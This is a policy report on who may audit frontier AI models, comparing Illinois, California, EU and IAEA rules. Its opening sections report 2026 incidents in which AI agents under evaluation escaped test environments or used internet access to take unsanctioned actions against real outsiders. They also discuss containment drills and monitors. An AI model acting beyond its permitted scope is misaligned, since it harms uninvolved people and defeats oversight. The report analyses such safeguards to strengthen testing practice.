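Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives a milder account, tracing the problem to a "single evaluation scenario" in which engineers had given an invented company a name that matched a real web domain. Anthropic reported that its first three incidents each involved a different scenario. If Anthropic is right, the connection was open in several exercises over several months, which looks more like a missing routine check than one engineer's mistake.

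In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models escaped a supposedly sealed environment by exploiting a flaw nobody knew about, whereas Irregular's environment had been left open. A tester therefore has to check both that the environment is closed and that a capable model can't open it.

A public body, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), had a similar problem. On 28 July it noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems. It had run one hacking challenge 122 times, and in 10 of those runs an agent had taken unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access without explicitly telling them what they must not do with it.

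The institute had incidents in ten of 122 runs, or about 8 per cent, while Irregular reports a rate of fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. All the institute's agents had internet access by design, whereas Irregular's mostly stayed inside the simulation, so the lower rate doesn't show that Irregular is the safer tester. It is more useful to compare how the incidents were found. The institute's own security team spotted the problem and contained it within about an hour. Anthropic found its cases up to several months later, by reading old transcripts.

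### Should safe testing be a condition of eligibility?

The rules adopted so far mainly protect the developer's information, if they address an auditor's security at all. Irregular could probably have met such a condition, since it reports no evidence that anyone breached a client's systems or leaked a client's data. The people harmed were outsiders who had no contract with anyone involved. A developer negotiating with a tester has more reason to protect its own secrets than to protect outsiders, so the law should probably require any auditor that runs models capable of hacking to contain them safely.

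It is harder to say what an official would check. In Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*, Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, blamed human error and time pressure, and said that the isolation controls "were not set up as they were intended" for those tests. An official who had read Irregular's written procedures in the spring of 2026 might well have approved them. Irregular typically turned evaluations around in 48 to 72 hours, and a developer in a hurry can impose that deadline just as easily on an eligible auditor. Anthropic also accepts that both sides could have validated the set-up better and reviewed the logs more thoroughly, so an examination of Irregular alone would have covered only part of the failure.

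An official assessing a candidate auditor would learn more from a practical drill than from the candidate's written procedures. An examiner would open an internet connection in the candidate's test environment without warning. The candidate would pass if its checks found the connection before the test started, or if its monitoring stopped a harmless practice agent that tried to use it. The drill would take an afternoon, and the result wouldn't depend on how well the candidate writes.

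A flat ban on internet access would be simpler to enforce, but it would make some tests less informative, because real attackers use the internet. Lahav and UK AISI have argued that controlled access may be the best way to test some hacking abilities. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is already very difficult to learn much from test results beyond the specific test setting. Anthropic now treats isolation as the default. If an evaluation of an unreleased model needs the internet, Anthropic works with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that leaves its permitted scope. That would make a sensible legal criterion too, although the law would need to set a numerical threshold for "reliably" or appoint an examiner to judge it.

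One incident should not automatically disqualify an auditor. Such a rule would have excluded both Irregular and UK AISI, which have few replacements, and it would favour testers who never check their old logs. Concealment is a better ground for exclusion. On 7 August, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reported that Irregular would not say whether clients other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were affected. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google confirmed in September that its model had been involved, and that Irregular says it told the relevant developers in late July.

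Irregular may have felt bound to let each client speak first, and its post attributes its timing to respect for their disclosure processes. An ordinary confidentiality duty can therefore delay a warning to the public. The duty should have an exception requiring an auditor that learns its test has harmed an outsider to tell the victim and a public authority within a few days, even if the client objects. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports security experts' complaint that the company's account left key questions unanswered, and notes that the account gave no total for the incidents, a figure that a public authority could have demanded.

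The auditor would also need detailed records of its tests. SC Media's commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* proposes that a tester who discovers a faulty configuration three months later should be able to tell each client whether that client's runs used it. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic ran a deliberately broad search of about 481 million transcripts. When an auditor applies, an official could check for this kind of record-keeping by picking an old test and asking for its exact settings.

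### When the developer sets the security conditions

Since August 2026, Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a list of practices. The test environment should have no internet access by default, and the tester should verify this before every evaluation. Before a run, the tester should have the model look for ways out of the environment, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sealed environment. The tester should also check that each challenge can be solved, because a model given an impossible task tends to look for a way around the rules. During the run, a monitor should follow the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and end the exercise if the model exceeds its scope. Anthropic later called these practices "requirements that third-party partners must meet".

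Most of this is good practice, and the incidents justify it, but it also works as an eligibility test that no legislature wrote. For example, four security researchers at a university might have published respected tests of hacking ability and have no financial ties to any developer. They could help to satisfy the Illinois Act as an accounting firm's subcontractor, and California might designate them. But they would not get access to the model, despite meeting every legal criterion, because they have no second sealed environment and nobody to answer alerts overnight.

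A developer could use security as a pretext for rejecting a critical auditor, but this is a possibility rather than a documented abuse, since Anthropic's post does not mention turning any tester away. Where the developer chooses its own auditor, as in Illinois, it can reject a candidate without a security reason. The problem would be more serious if a regulator chose the auditor, because a security objection could then let the developer block a critic it could not otherwise refuse.

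Publishing the requirements is one protection. Anthropic has done so and says it follows them internally, which makes it easier to notice if the company demands more of a critic than of its own staff. As another protection, the developer could provide the secure workplace. If the four researchers worked on the developer's premises and machines, they would have to meet far fewer of the requirements themselves, but the developer could then watch their tests. The European Commission's power to turn off logging addresses this problem.

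The Commission also makes the final decision on its experts, and a developer must not impose technical or other constraints on access that "materially impede" an appropriate evaluation. In private audits, a regulator could similarly overrule a developer that rejected an auditor on security grounds, and the developer would have to give the regulator written reasons for the rejection. An auditor that had passed the containment drill and a security inspection would have a presumption in its favour.

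Developers should keep some ability to add conditions, because they can act faster than any legislature or standards body. Anthropic had new practices in place about a month after it disclosed the incidents. A reasonable compromise would let a developer impose a new security condition on all its auditors immediately, but the condition would expire after 60 days unless the regulator approved it.

### How Stein and colleagues choose between public and private auditors

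If an audit requires this much secrecy and control, a government might do it better than a private firm. To find out, Stein and colleagues studied nine existing auditing regimes, mostly in the United States, including those for aviation, medical software, company accounts and radio devices. They divided each audit into developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it, and recorded who did each part. They used the findings to develop a three-step logic.

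To choose between a public and a private auditor, a policymaker first judges how critical the audit is. An audit is more critical if the potential harm to outsiders is large, the risks are poorly understood, the auditor must see sensitive information, or verifying the company's claims is costly. The more critical the audit, the stronger the case for a public body or an auditor appointed by one.

The next consideration is efficiency, meaning which auditors already have the staff, expertise and access, or could acquire them most cheaply. This favours private firms when there are many routine audits or when the work doesn't require sensitive information.

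In the last step, the policymaker matches the work to a type of auditor. Public bodies are potentially the most independent but are slow to expand. Auditors selected by a company are flexible but may be lenient so that it selects them again. Private auditors appointed by a public body have specialist skills and an incentive to do good work so that the public body appoints them again, which fits what happened in Gujarat.

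The paper's worked example is the cybersecurity of American nuclear power stations.

| Factor | What the researchers measured | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to outsiders | Official classification of the risk as "catastrophic" | High |
| Uncertainty about the risk | Over 2,000 pages of international standards, with less than half of the standards still being developed | Medium |
| Sensitivity of information | Government classification as "restricted" | High |
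| Cost of verification | Need for inspections and simulations | Medium |
| Market concentration | Herfindahl index of 1,500 | High |
| Specialised skills | Salary of $122,000 for an analyst | Medium |
| Public attention | 43 million news search results | High |

The first four ratings make the audit highly critical, so independence matters most. Efficiency matters less than usual because the market is concentrated. With few plants to audit, a public body can manage without the flexibility of a private market, and public attention makes it easier to fund. These factors favor public auditors, which is roughly the actual arrangement. Public bodies judge the evidence and collect it together with the companies' own staff, while all types of auditor help develop the methods.

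For frontier AI, Stein and colleagues recommend dividing audits between private auditors and public bodies. Private auditors could carry out governance audits under public supervision, because these audits draw on established skills and mostly involve information that would do the public little harm if it leaked. They could also do many security audits and standard black-box tests under the same supervision. Public bodies or their appointees should carry out tests that concern critical risks, such as threats to national security, and that need grey- or white-box access and sensitive information.

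The recommendation is sensible, but the evidence for it is fairly weak. Stein and colleagues describe who audits in each industry but do not measure whether the audits work. Some of their measures are crude, such as counting pages of standards to gauge how well people understand a risk. The scores for AI are also very uncertain. AI's average across all the factors is between 1.7 and 2.86 on a scale from 1 (low) to 3 (high), depending on the assumptions. Accounting scores 1.43 and nuclear cybersecurity 2.66, so AI could be close to either.

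The framework leaves out a factor raised by the 2026 incidents, harm from the test itself. This risk makes hacking tests more critical, which by the paper's logic strengthens the case for public testers. But UK AISI's experience shows that a public tester can also lose control of a model, so any containment criterion should apply equally to government institutes. Jeffrey Ladish of the nonprofit Palisade Research similarly told The Indian Express that both testers and government regulators needed better safeguards. UK AISI paused its riskiest tests after the incident. It tightened internet controls, added live monitoring and reassessed the design of its tests before resuming most of the work, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped, but apparently no outside body had the power to require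 these steps.

### Objections to public auditors

Governments may not be able to recruit enough staff to audit frontier AI developers themselves. Stein and colleagues roughly estimate that a public body in a large jurisdiction such as the United States would need hundreds of staff, many of them technical specialists. They estimate that one threat might occupy up to a dozen auditors. With twelve auditors per threat, examining four threats at six developers at the same time would take 288 people. Relative to the size of the industry, matching the staffing of medical device oversight would take 100 to 200 people, and matching that of nuclear cybersecurity would take 1,250 to 2,000. Both ranges assume an American AI industry worth $25 billion, its size in 2024, and it has grown since.

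Developers, consultancies and nonprofits compete for the same specialists, while governments usually pay on fixed scales. Stein and colleagues suggest funding public bodies partly through fees on the industry, but more money doesn't help if the salary rules stay the same. They also suggest keeping a pool of accredited outside experts, with contracts agreed in advance. The public body would still choose the experts, but it could pay them a market rate for a few weeks' work.

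Public and private bodies can also share the work. In 2025 the US government's AI institute agreed to develop tests with the data company Scale AI, which would run them for developers. Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* argues that governments would otherwise have to build costly testing facilities of their own, though the company offers testing and so has an interest in making this argument. The planned subjects included mathematics, reasoning and coding, where leaks matter less, so the arrangement is broadly what Stein and colleagues would recommend for standard tests. But developers could choose not to share their results with the government, which would leave the institute unable to act on them.

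Political pressure is a harder problem, because a public auditor can be completely independent of the developer and still depend on a minister. A government may prefer a reassuring report if it wants its country's companies to win a technological race, or a damaging one if it is feuding with a company. Governments can also use access to models as leverage, as the British institute found when the Trump administration blocked the transfer of American models to it. The EU's regulation has a test for experts' independence from AI providers, but no comparable test for independence from the Commission, which appoints them. Useful criteria for a public auditor would include protecting its director from dismissal by ministers over a finding and requiring its technical staff to sign the conclusions.

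Secrecy may be the strongest objection to public auditors. If a government institute finds that a model could help someone attack a power grid, its government may classify the finding. The developer can then announce that the government tested its model, while outsiders cannot find out what the test showed. This risk will grow as governments take on more of the sensitive work. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking capabilities of American models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*).

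Private auditors also keep secrets, usually because their contracts require it. After the summer's incidents, UK AISI, a public body, was more open than Irregular, a private auditor. UK AISI published a 35-page technical report with the number of runs and harmful actions, while Irregular withheld its total. However, an institute may be more open about its own mistake than about a weakness that a hostile state could exploit.

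A government can keep the details of a dangerous finding secret and still publish the conclusion. It could require its institute to publish which model it tested, for which risks and for how long, and whether the safeguards were adequate. The rest could go in a classified annex. Security-cleared members of a legislative committee could read the annex and say publicly whether the published conclusion matched it.

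## How much discretion the rules leave, and to whom

Whether a government institute or a private firm does the audit, someone has to decide whether the auditor is good enough, and someone has to decide what the auditor will do. These are separate powers, often held by different people. California's SB 813 gives a state agency wide discretion over who becomes an independent verification organisation (IVO), then lets each applicant propose its own tests. A legislature could instead prescribe the tests and how to run them, and let anyone who follows those rules do the audit.

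Strict rules on who may audit can achieve little if auditors are free to choose their methods. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 1 per cent of attempts. A tester who allows it two attempts has a 2 per cent chance of seeing it succeed at least once, while one who allows 100 attempts has a 63 per cent chance. Both testers could be well qualified and have no ties to the developer.

### Who decides what

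Illinois legislators set a few conditions for the auditor and left the developer to apply them. Late amendments clarified the auditor's qualifications, among other points, in response to concerns from Senate Republicans, the advocacy group Secure AI, Anthropic and the state's emergency management agency, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. The agency has no express power to add conditions. The auditing standards the Act refers to don't explain how to test a frontier model, so the auditor will have to choose its methods and describe them in its report.

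Under AB 1405, California's registration law, an auditor first judges its own eligibility, and the state's Government Operations Agency will probably investigate only if someone complains. The text at CalMatters requires auditors' methods to follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Few exist for frontier models, so auditors will mostly rely on their own operating procedures, and they may redact trade secrets from the copies the agency publishes. The agency can later limit some of this discretion by adopting further professional standards on independence and competence, which doesn't require new legislation.

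The European Union's Code of Practice gives developers more choice over which external evaluator to use than over whether to use one. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the final Code makes external evaluation mandatory in most cases, despite earlier discussions about dropping the requirement. The think tank interface had proposed exempting developers only if a four-week search found no qualified assessor, and having the EU's AI Office run an accreditation scheme. The final Code's example of an adequate search also lasts about four weeks, but there is no accreditation scheme, so the developer itself judges whether its search failed.

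### When a precise criterion is worth writing

Legal scholars call a precise command a "rule" and an open one a "standard" (not to be confused with technical standards such as ISO/IEC 42006). Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, an economic analysis of the choice between them, distinguishes the two by when their content is decided. Legislators or officials decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, while whoever applies a standard to a case decides what it requires afterwards. Rules therefore tend to cost more to create, and standards more to interpret and apply.

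It follows that a precise criterion pays for itself if enough similar cases come up. The break-even number of cases is the extra cost of writing the precise version divided by the amount it saves each time someone applies it:

*n* = (cost of writing the rule − cost of writing the standard) ÷ (cost of applying the standard − cost of applying the rule)

In an example with invented figures, an agency could spend $50,000 to adopt the criterion "no financial dependence" or $600,000 to adopt a numerical cap on fees. The cap costs more because officials must study auditors' accounts, consult the industry and decide how to treat parent companies. Each case then costs $27,000 to investigate under the open wording but $2,000 under the cap. The cap saves $25,000 per case, so it recovers its extra $550,000 after 22 cases. If six developers each have one audit a year, that takes nearly four years. If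 officials have to rewrite the cap after three years, the agency won't recover the full extra cost.

Precise criteria seem poorly suited to judging technical competence in a field with few audited companies and fast-changing methods. A detailed list of the evaluation techniques an auditor must master could be out of date before officials had applied it a dozen times. This objection is weaker for independence. A ban on owning shares takes little work to write, because officials can copy it from accountancy, and new testing methods won't make it obsolete. Precise criteria are also easier to justify under a broad law, which produces more cases. AB 1405 covers audits of any AI system's compliance with state law, including systems far less capable than frontier models, so the agency could apply the same 12-month bar to hundreds of auditors.

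The number of cases may soon grow for frontier developers too. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that she expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit".

The costs in the formula are those of a neutral official or judge. In Illinois the developer applies the criterion, and it can ask its lawyers for a favourable reading at very little expense. The main drawback of an open criterion there is the risk of a biased decision. Precision is worth more when the person deciding has a stake in the answer, even if the question comes up only six times a year.

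Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to follow a requirement if they can easily work out how it applies to them before they act. An evaluator that knew of a 15 per cent cap on fees could turn down a contract that would take it over the limit. An evaluator told only to avoid "financial dependence" might sign the contract and learn two years later that it had lost its eligibility, or turn down harmless work out of caution.

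A rule's precision doesn't depend on how detailed it is. A 12-month bar on all former employees is precise and simple, while AB 1405's narrower bar excludes fewer harmless cases but is harder to apply.

Large companies can also influence how regulators interpret an open criterion. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser modelled firms that must act before a regulator has decided what a standard requires. In their model, firms that are large relative to the market choose their actions to influence where the regulator eventually sets the requirement. They cannot do this if the rule is fixed beforehand. Six American developers are large relative to their market. If most of them hire consultancies that also sell them other services, even without intending to influence the rule, an official who later has to interpret "independent" will find that a strict reading would disqualify most of the existing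 auditors.

California legislators have removed independent audit requirements from several AI bills, including the one that became the state's 2025 law on frontier developers, and vague eligibility criteria may be part of the reason. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), a staff analysis from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, suggests that the main obstacle was the lack of a framework for who may audit, by what standards and with what accountability. That inference rests largely on a letter from business groups that opposed AB 1405, and they may have had other reasons for disliking compulsory audits.

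### Five candidates under the same rules

Five hypothetical candidates show how much the current wording leaves undecided. Each applies to conduct a compliance audit in Illinois and under AB 1405, to be designated as an IVO under SB 813, and to evaluate a model in the EU.

- An accounting firm licensed in California owns no shares in the developer and sells it nothing else. It has two AI safety specialists on contract.
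- A non-profit evaluator takes no fees. The developer gives it model credits worth $400,000 for the audit and another $300,000 for unrelated research, together equal to 3.5 per cent of its annual budget.
- A commercial tester earns 30 per cent of its income from each of three developers. It designed and ran this developer's hacking tests last spring, and the audit would cover those tests.
- A government institute from outside the EU has tested frontier models for several years.
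- A university team includes a researcher who left the developer seven months ago. She worked on the monitoring system that the team would examine, and has since sold her shares.

In the table, "settled" means that the wording gives a clear answer, and "open" means that someone has to use judgement.

| Candidate | Illinois Act | AB 1405 | SB 813 | EU Code | Appointment by the European Commission |
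|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting firm | Partly settled: it has no financial interest. Its competence is open | Partly settled: its profession's rules apply. Its competence under them is open | Open: is its expertise "sufficient"? | Open, probably no: it has little experience of testing models | Open: depends on the expertise the Commission asks for |
| Non-profit with credits | Open: are research credits a financial interest? | Open: would the credits be expected to impair its objectivity? | Open: do its safeguards protect its judgement? | Open, probably yes: the credits are a small share of its budget | Open: the credits may count against it |
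| Commercial tester | Open, probably yes: fees are probably not a financial interest | Settled: no, because it would evaluate its own tests | Open: do the fees affect its judgement? | Open: does 30 per cent of income amount to dependence? | Open: its contracts count against it |
| Government institute | Open: is it a "third party"? | Open: is it a "person, partnership, or corporation"? | Open: is it one of the bodies that can be an auditor? | Open, probably yes: it is experienced and does not depend on the developer | Open, probably yes, for the same reasons |
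| University team | Partly settled: her old job is no bar, but the team must disclose any conflict. Its competence is open | Partly settled: she must stay off the audit. Her colleagues' competence is open | Open: does her old job threaten the team's independence? | Open: does her old job make the team dependent? | Open: her recent employment counts against the team |

The wording of the rules fully determines one of the 25 results and partly determines four. All five are under the Illinois Act and AB 1405, where no official vets an auditor before the work begins. The drafters of SB 813 and of the rules for Commission appointments could leave more open because they had named an official to decide. The discretion in the EU Code is harder to justify this way because the developer makes the first decision.

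The only settled result is that a laboratory can't conduct an audit that requires it to judge the adequacy of hacking tests it designed for the developer. AB 1405 forbids an auditor to evaluate its own work, and it lists "assessment" as part of that work, alongside systems, processes and controls. The developer could still hire the laboratory by leaving the hacking tests out of the audit's scope, perhaps with a separate firm to cover them. This may be easy to arrange, because the law does not specify who sets the scope.

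An accounting firm's subcontractors may find it harder to qualify than the firm does. AB 1405's special route covers the firm's "partners, shareholders, owners, and employees" but does not list outside contractors. If the firm brings in an evaluation laboratory, the laboratory may have to register separately and meet the ordinary conflict-of-interest rules, depending on whether its part of the work counts as conducting an audit. The same uncertainty applies to the firm's two specialists on contract.

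The definitions leave it unclear whether a government institute could serve as an auditor. The Illinois General Assembly defined "person" to include only nongovernmental organisations, but the audit clause uses "third party", which is undefined. SB 813's list of possible auditors includes academic institutions and nonprofits but not government bodies. The drafters had private auditors in mind and probably weren't trying to exclude an institute such as UK AISI. Most institutes would be reluctant to let a developer "retain" them anyway.

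The rules differ on who first judges whether the non-profit's $300,000 in credits creates a financial interest. In Illinois, it is the developer that gave the credits. Under AB 1405, it is the non-profit, which wants the work. Under SB 813, it is a state official with no stake in the answer. All three could honestly reach the same conclusion, but an outsider would have most reason to trust the official's.

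### Licensing private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed giving private bodies far more discretion over methods. Under their plan, a government chooses the result it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. Private companies work out how to achieve it and apply for licences to act as regulators. Every AI company in the relevant field must buy oversight from a licensed regulator of its choice. The regulators compete on cost and the quality of their methods. The government measures the results and can withdraw the licence of a regulator whose clients fall short.

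Officials would need to know whether the regulators' clients were causing too much harm, but not the best way to test a model. That is plausible for harms that happen often enough to measure. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation in 10,000, a government can track the rate every month and compare regulators.

Catastrophes are too rare for officials to judge regulators by whether their clients cause one. Suppose that a lax regulator's clients each have a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and that a careful regulator's clients each have a 0.1 per cent chance. If each regulator has three clients, the lax one has an 86 per cent chance of going five years without a catastrophe, and the careful one has a 98.5 per cent chance. Officials could hardly tell them apart until a catastrophe happened. They could look at substitutes instead, such as near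 misses, or have someone repeat a sample of each regulator's tests. But choosing good substitutes takes much of the technical knowledge that judging regulators by outcomes was meant to make unnecessary.

### How SB 813 changed

SB 813 started out fairly close to this plan, offering developers a legal benefit rather than compelling them. A fiscal note reproduced by the Office of Senate Floor Analyses in January 2026, apparently written about an earlier draft, describes the state's Department of Justice choosing the private bodies, then called MROs. It also mentions a "rebuttable presumption". If someone sued a certified developer over harm from its model, the court would presume that the developer had taken proper care unless the other side proved otherwise. That would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, and to seek it from whichever body granted it most easily.

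The January 2026 version would have set up a state commission to designate IVOs. Each applicant would submit a plan, and the commission would decide whether the plan ensured acceptable mitigation of risk. An IVO would certify models that met its requirements and decertify those that no longer did. It could also adopt regulations "as necessary", an unusual power for a private body. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, argued that IVOs could adjust their oversight as technology and risks changed. The trade association TechNet replied that the bill lacked "clear incentives and sufficient guardrails". The Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Consumer Attorneys of California also opposed the bill.

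By the 1 July hearing, the bill had moved discretion over methods from the IVOs to the state. A seven-member commission would write a minimum compliance standard and an "advanced safety standard", and the IVOs would assess models against the second. The legal benefit to developers had also shrunk. Under amendments described by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the fact that a developer had undergone such an audit would be relevant to a lawsuit but would not decide it.

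The final text, published by GovBuddy, drops the commission, the two tiers and the power to certify models. The Government Operations Agency will designate the independent verification organizations (IVOs), and applicants again propose their own benchmarks and methods. IVOs therefore have wide discretion over methods, but their approval counts for much less than it would have under the early drafts, and no developer has to seek it.

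The final law also lacks a way to judge IVOs by results, which was central to Clark and Hadfield's plan. An IVO's annual report must cover its methods, changes to its governance or funding that bear on its independence, and changes to its application. The report need not cover what the audits found or whether any model the IVO had assessed later caused harm. The grounds the agency must consider for suspending an IVO include misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, poor documentation and conduct that calls its competence into question. A serious accident at a developer the IVO had just assessed might raise such questions, but the law does not list an accident as a ground in itself.

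In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, a federal proposal that would require large frontier developers to retain a licensed IVO twice a year. A federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would set the IVOs' qualifications and conflict-of-interest rules, review the results of their audits and revoke the licences of those that broke the rules. Because the Center would see the results of every audit, it could at least notice if an IVO never found anything wrong.

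### Lenient methods and inexpert agencies

If applicants propose their own methods, a developer looking for an easy audit can get one from an honest auditor. It can read the published summaries and choose an IVO that gives a model two attempts at a dangerous task over one that gives it 100, even though the agency approved both. The weaker legal benefit reduces this temptation, because a lawyer for an injured person could tell the jury about the two attempts. A better safeguard would be for the agency to set minimum standards for the choices that most affect results, such as the number of attempts, and leave the rest to the IVOs.

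Setting that floor requires expertise that a general-purpose state agency may not have. The California Chamber of Commerce said of the July version that no seven people could have the expertise to evaluate standards and auditing methods for every industry that uses AI. The criticism is fair, but it is weaker against the enacted law, because judging an applicant's methods is easier than writing standards for everyone. The agency can also draw on its working groups, which include engineers from competing AI companies. Their rivalry may stop any one company from shaping the criteria to suit itself, but all of the companies would benefit from lenient auditors.

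Expertise also costs money. The Government Operations Agency expected to spend $5 million to $10 million a year on AB 1405's enrolment programme, according to an analysis the Senate Committee on Appropriations prepared for an August 2025 hearing. The estimate was for the bill's 9 July 2025 version, under which auditors would enrol on a website, supply information and pay a fee, and the public could report misconduct. The money would have paid for building and running the system, managing data, handling complaints and coordinating enforcement. The agency would not have tested auditors' competence. That version applied only to audits that a state law required an independent third party to carry out, whereas the enacted law covers more audits and gives the agency power to investigate. The figure is therefore only a rough guide to the register's cost, and it is of little use for estimating the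 cost of judging IVOs under SB 813.

Registration fees could unintentionally become an eligibility criterion. AB 1405 lets the agency charge annual fees up to the reasonable cost of running the programme. If 50 auditors split a $5 million cost equally, each would pay $100,000. A large accounting firm could easily afford this, but a university team might decide not to register. The legislature could avoid this by paying part of the cost from general taxation, or by letting the agency scale the fee to an auditor's income.

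The California Board of Accountancy was concerned that the 2025 version would create "inconsistencies in who can perform the audits". The enacted law allows some inconsistency, because the board will judge the competence of accounting firms, the Government Operations Agency will judge that of everyone else, and neither has to follow the other's interpretation.

### Challenging a decision

Decisions based on precise criteria are easier to contest than decisions based on open ones. If the agency removes an auditor for assigning a developer's former employee to that developer's audit too soon, the auditor can produce her employment records. An applicant rejected for lacking "sufficient technical expertise" has to dispute an official's opinion, and a court would probably defer to the official.

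The Chamber of Commerce complained that the July version of SB 813 did not specify whether the commission's standards would go through the state's formal procedure for regulations, with public notice, comment and judicial review. The enacted law does not specify this either, whereas AB 1405 expressly requires the procedure for its own regulations. California agencies generally have to use the procedure for any rule that they apply to everyone, whatever they call the rule. If the agency skipped it, a rejected applicant could argue that the designation criteria were invalid.

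SB 813 requires the agency to publish its criteria but not to explain individual decisions. Publishing reasons would gradually make the open criterion more precise without anyone having to draft a cap. For example, if the agency announced that it had refused an applicant with 70 per cent of its income from one developer and accepted another with 20 per cent, later applicants would know roughly where they stood. This would take little work, because there are only a few dozen likely applicants and the agency could write a page or two on each. However, enough decisions would take years to accumulate, and the early ones might influence later ones too much.

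An appeal usually protects only an auditor that the agency refuses. If the agency designates an auditor too close to a developer, rival auditors and the public have the most reason to object, but SB 813 gives them no specific way to do so. AB 1405's website is more useful because anyone can report misconduct there, although members of the public will seldom know enough about an auditor's contracts to make a good complaint.

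In Illinois, a developer may hire any qualified firm it likes, so a rejected bidder has nobody to appeal to. The main check is the Attorney General, who can sue a developer that fails to have an independent audit "as required", and could presumably argue that an audit by an unqualified or conflicted firm does not count. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company that the audit duty covers. A developer might worry more about the publicity than the fine. The legislature could strengthen the check by requiring developers to publish, before the audit starts, their reasons for choosing an auditor, so that others have time to object.

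Periodic review would catch auditors who were suitable when they applied but no longer are. SB 813 sets no expiry date for a designation, but the agency could set one in its procedures, for instance three years. At renewal, it could have someone redo part of one or two old audits. The agency would learn more from this than from the IVO's annual description of its own methods.

Removal has different consequences under the two Californian laws. An auditor removed from AB 1405's register can no longer lawfully conduct covered audits, though it can contest the removal first, whereas an IVO that loses its designation loses only a title. Under either law, the agency will hesitate to remove an auditor if it is one of only three organisations that can test for biological risks. Brundage and colleagues propose endorsing auditors by specialty, which would make the decision easier because the agency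 could withdraw one endorsement and leave the others in place.

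## Eligibility of inspectors and auditors under treaties

California's senators rewrote AB 1405's employment rules five days before the final votes, without needing any other government's consent. Changing the same rules in a treaty would require persuading the other parties, some of which might prefer the old wording. Methods of testing models could easily change before the parties agreed.

A treaty also changes who is likely to object to an auditor. Under domestic law, the developer may want a lenient auditor, but the government that passed the law presumably wants a good one. Under a treaty, the government may side with the developer because it regards the company as a national asset. It also has a legitimate worry that an inspector who understands a model well enough to spot a violation can learn how the developer built it, and may take that knowledge home to a rival country. Governments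 therefore care about an inspector's nationality at least as much as her qualifications.

No treaty yet sends inspectors into AI companies, but governments have decades of experience in deciding who may inspect their nuclear and chemical plants.

### How the IAEA assigns inspectors to a state

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons use their nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. It has a separate safeguards agreement with each state. Its Director General negotiates these agreements from a template, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually cited by its document number, INFCIRC/153.

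An inspector has to pass two selections. The agency first hires her under its own criteria, and then "designates" her for a particular state. An IAEA document on inspectors explains that designation means assignment to a task, as distinct from recruitment. Under INFCIRC/153, it works as follows:

1. The Director General sends the state the official's name, qualifications, nationality, grade and any other relevant details.
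2. The state has 30 days to say whether it accepts her.
3. If it does, the Director General may designate her and informs the state.
4. The state can object at any later time, and the Director General then withdraws the designation.

When a state objects to an inspector, the agency has to propose someone else. The IAEA template doesn't require the state to give a reason, and sets no criteria for a reasonable objection. A state may therefore refuse an inspector because of her inexperience, her nationality, or even her competence.

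The only limit is that the Director General can refer "repeated refusal" that would impede inspections to the agency's 35-government Board of Governors "with a view to appropriate action". The template doesn't specify how many refusals count as repeated or what action would be appropriate. Elsewhere it allows the Board to call on a state to take urgent steps, and to report that the agency cannot verify what has happened to the state's nuclear material. Governments would probably hesitate to use such serious measures in a dispute over a few inspectors.

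### Iran's use of its veto

On 16 September 2023 Iran told the agency that it was withdrawing the designation of several inspectors. *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran* (Grossi, 2023) describes them as among the agency's most experienced experts, with unique knowledge of enrichment, the process that can make uranium suitable for reactors or, if taken further, for bombs. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, estimated that Iran had removed about a third of the core group of experienced inspectors assigned to the country. If the remaining inspectors had taken over all of the group's work, each would have had to do about 50% more.

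Al-Monitor's *IAEA blasts Iran over latest inspector exclusion* (2023) reported that Iran's foreign ministry called the move retaliation for "political abuses" by the United States, France, Germany and Britain. That reason was unrelated to the inspectors' competence or honesty. The four governments protested in the *Joint Statement on Iran's De-Designation of Experienced IAEA Inspectors* (2023), published by the German Federal Foreign Office. Grossi condemned the withdrawals as "disproportionate and unprecedented", but acknowledged that Iran's safeguards agreement formally permitted them.

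Two months later, Grossi was still calling the loss a "very serious blow", according to Reuters' *Iran's barring of inspectors is serious blow to IAEA's work, Grossi says* (2023). The Board met that November and took no action against Iran, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Condemns Iran for Failure to Cooperate* notes. The limit on refusals was of little use here because enforcing it depended on the Board, whose member governments had many other issues to settle with Iran.

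Stricter competence criteria would not have helped either. The excluded inspectors would have passed any plausible test, and a harder test would have left fewer qualified people to replace them. A state's power to veto individual inspectors does the most damage where the fewest people have the necessary expertise. In AI, a government could seriously weaken an inspection by refusing the two or three people who best understand how a model might hide its abilities.

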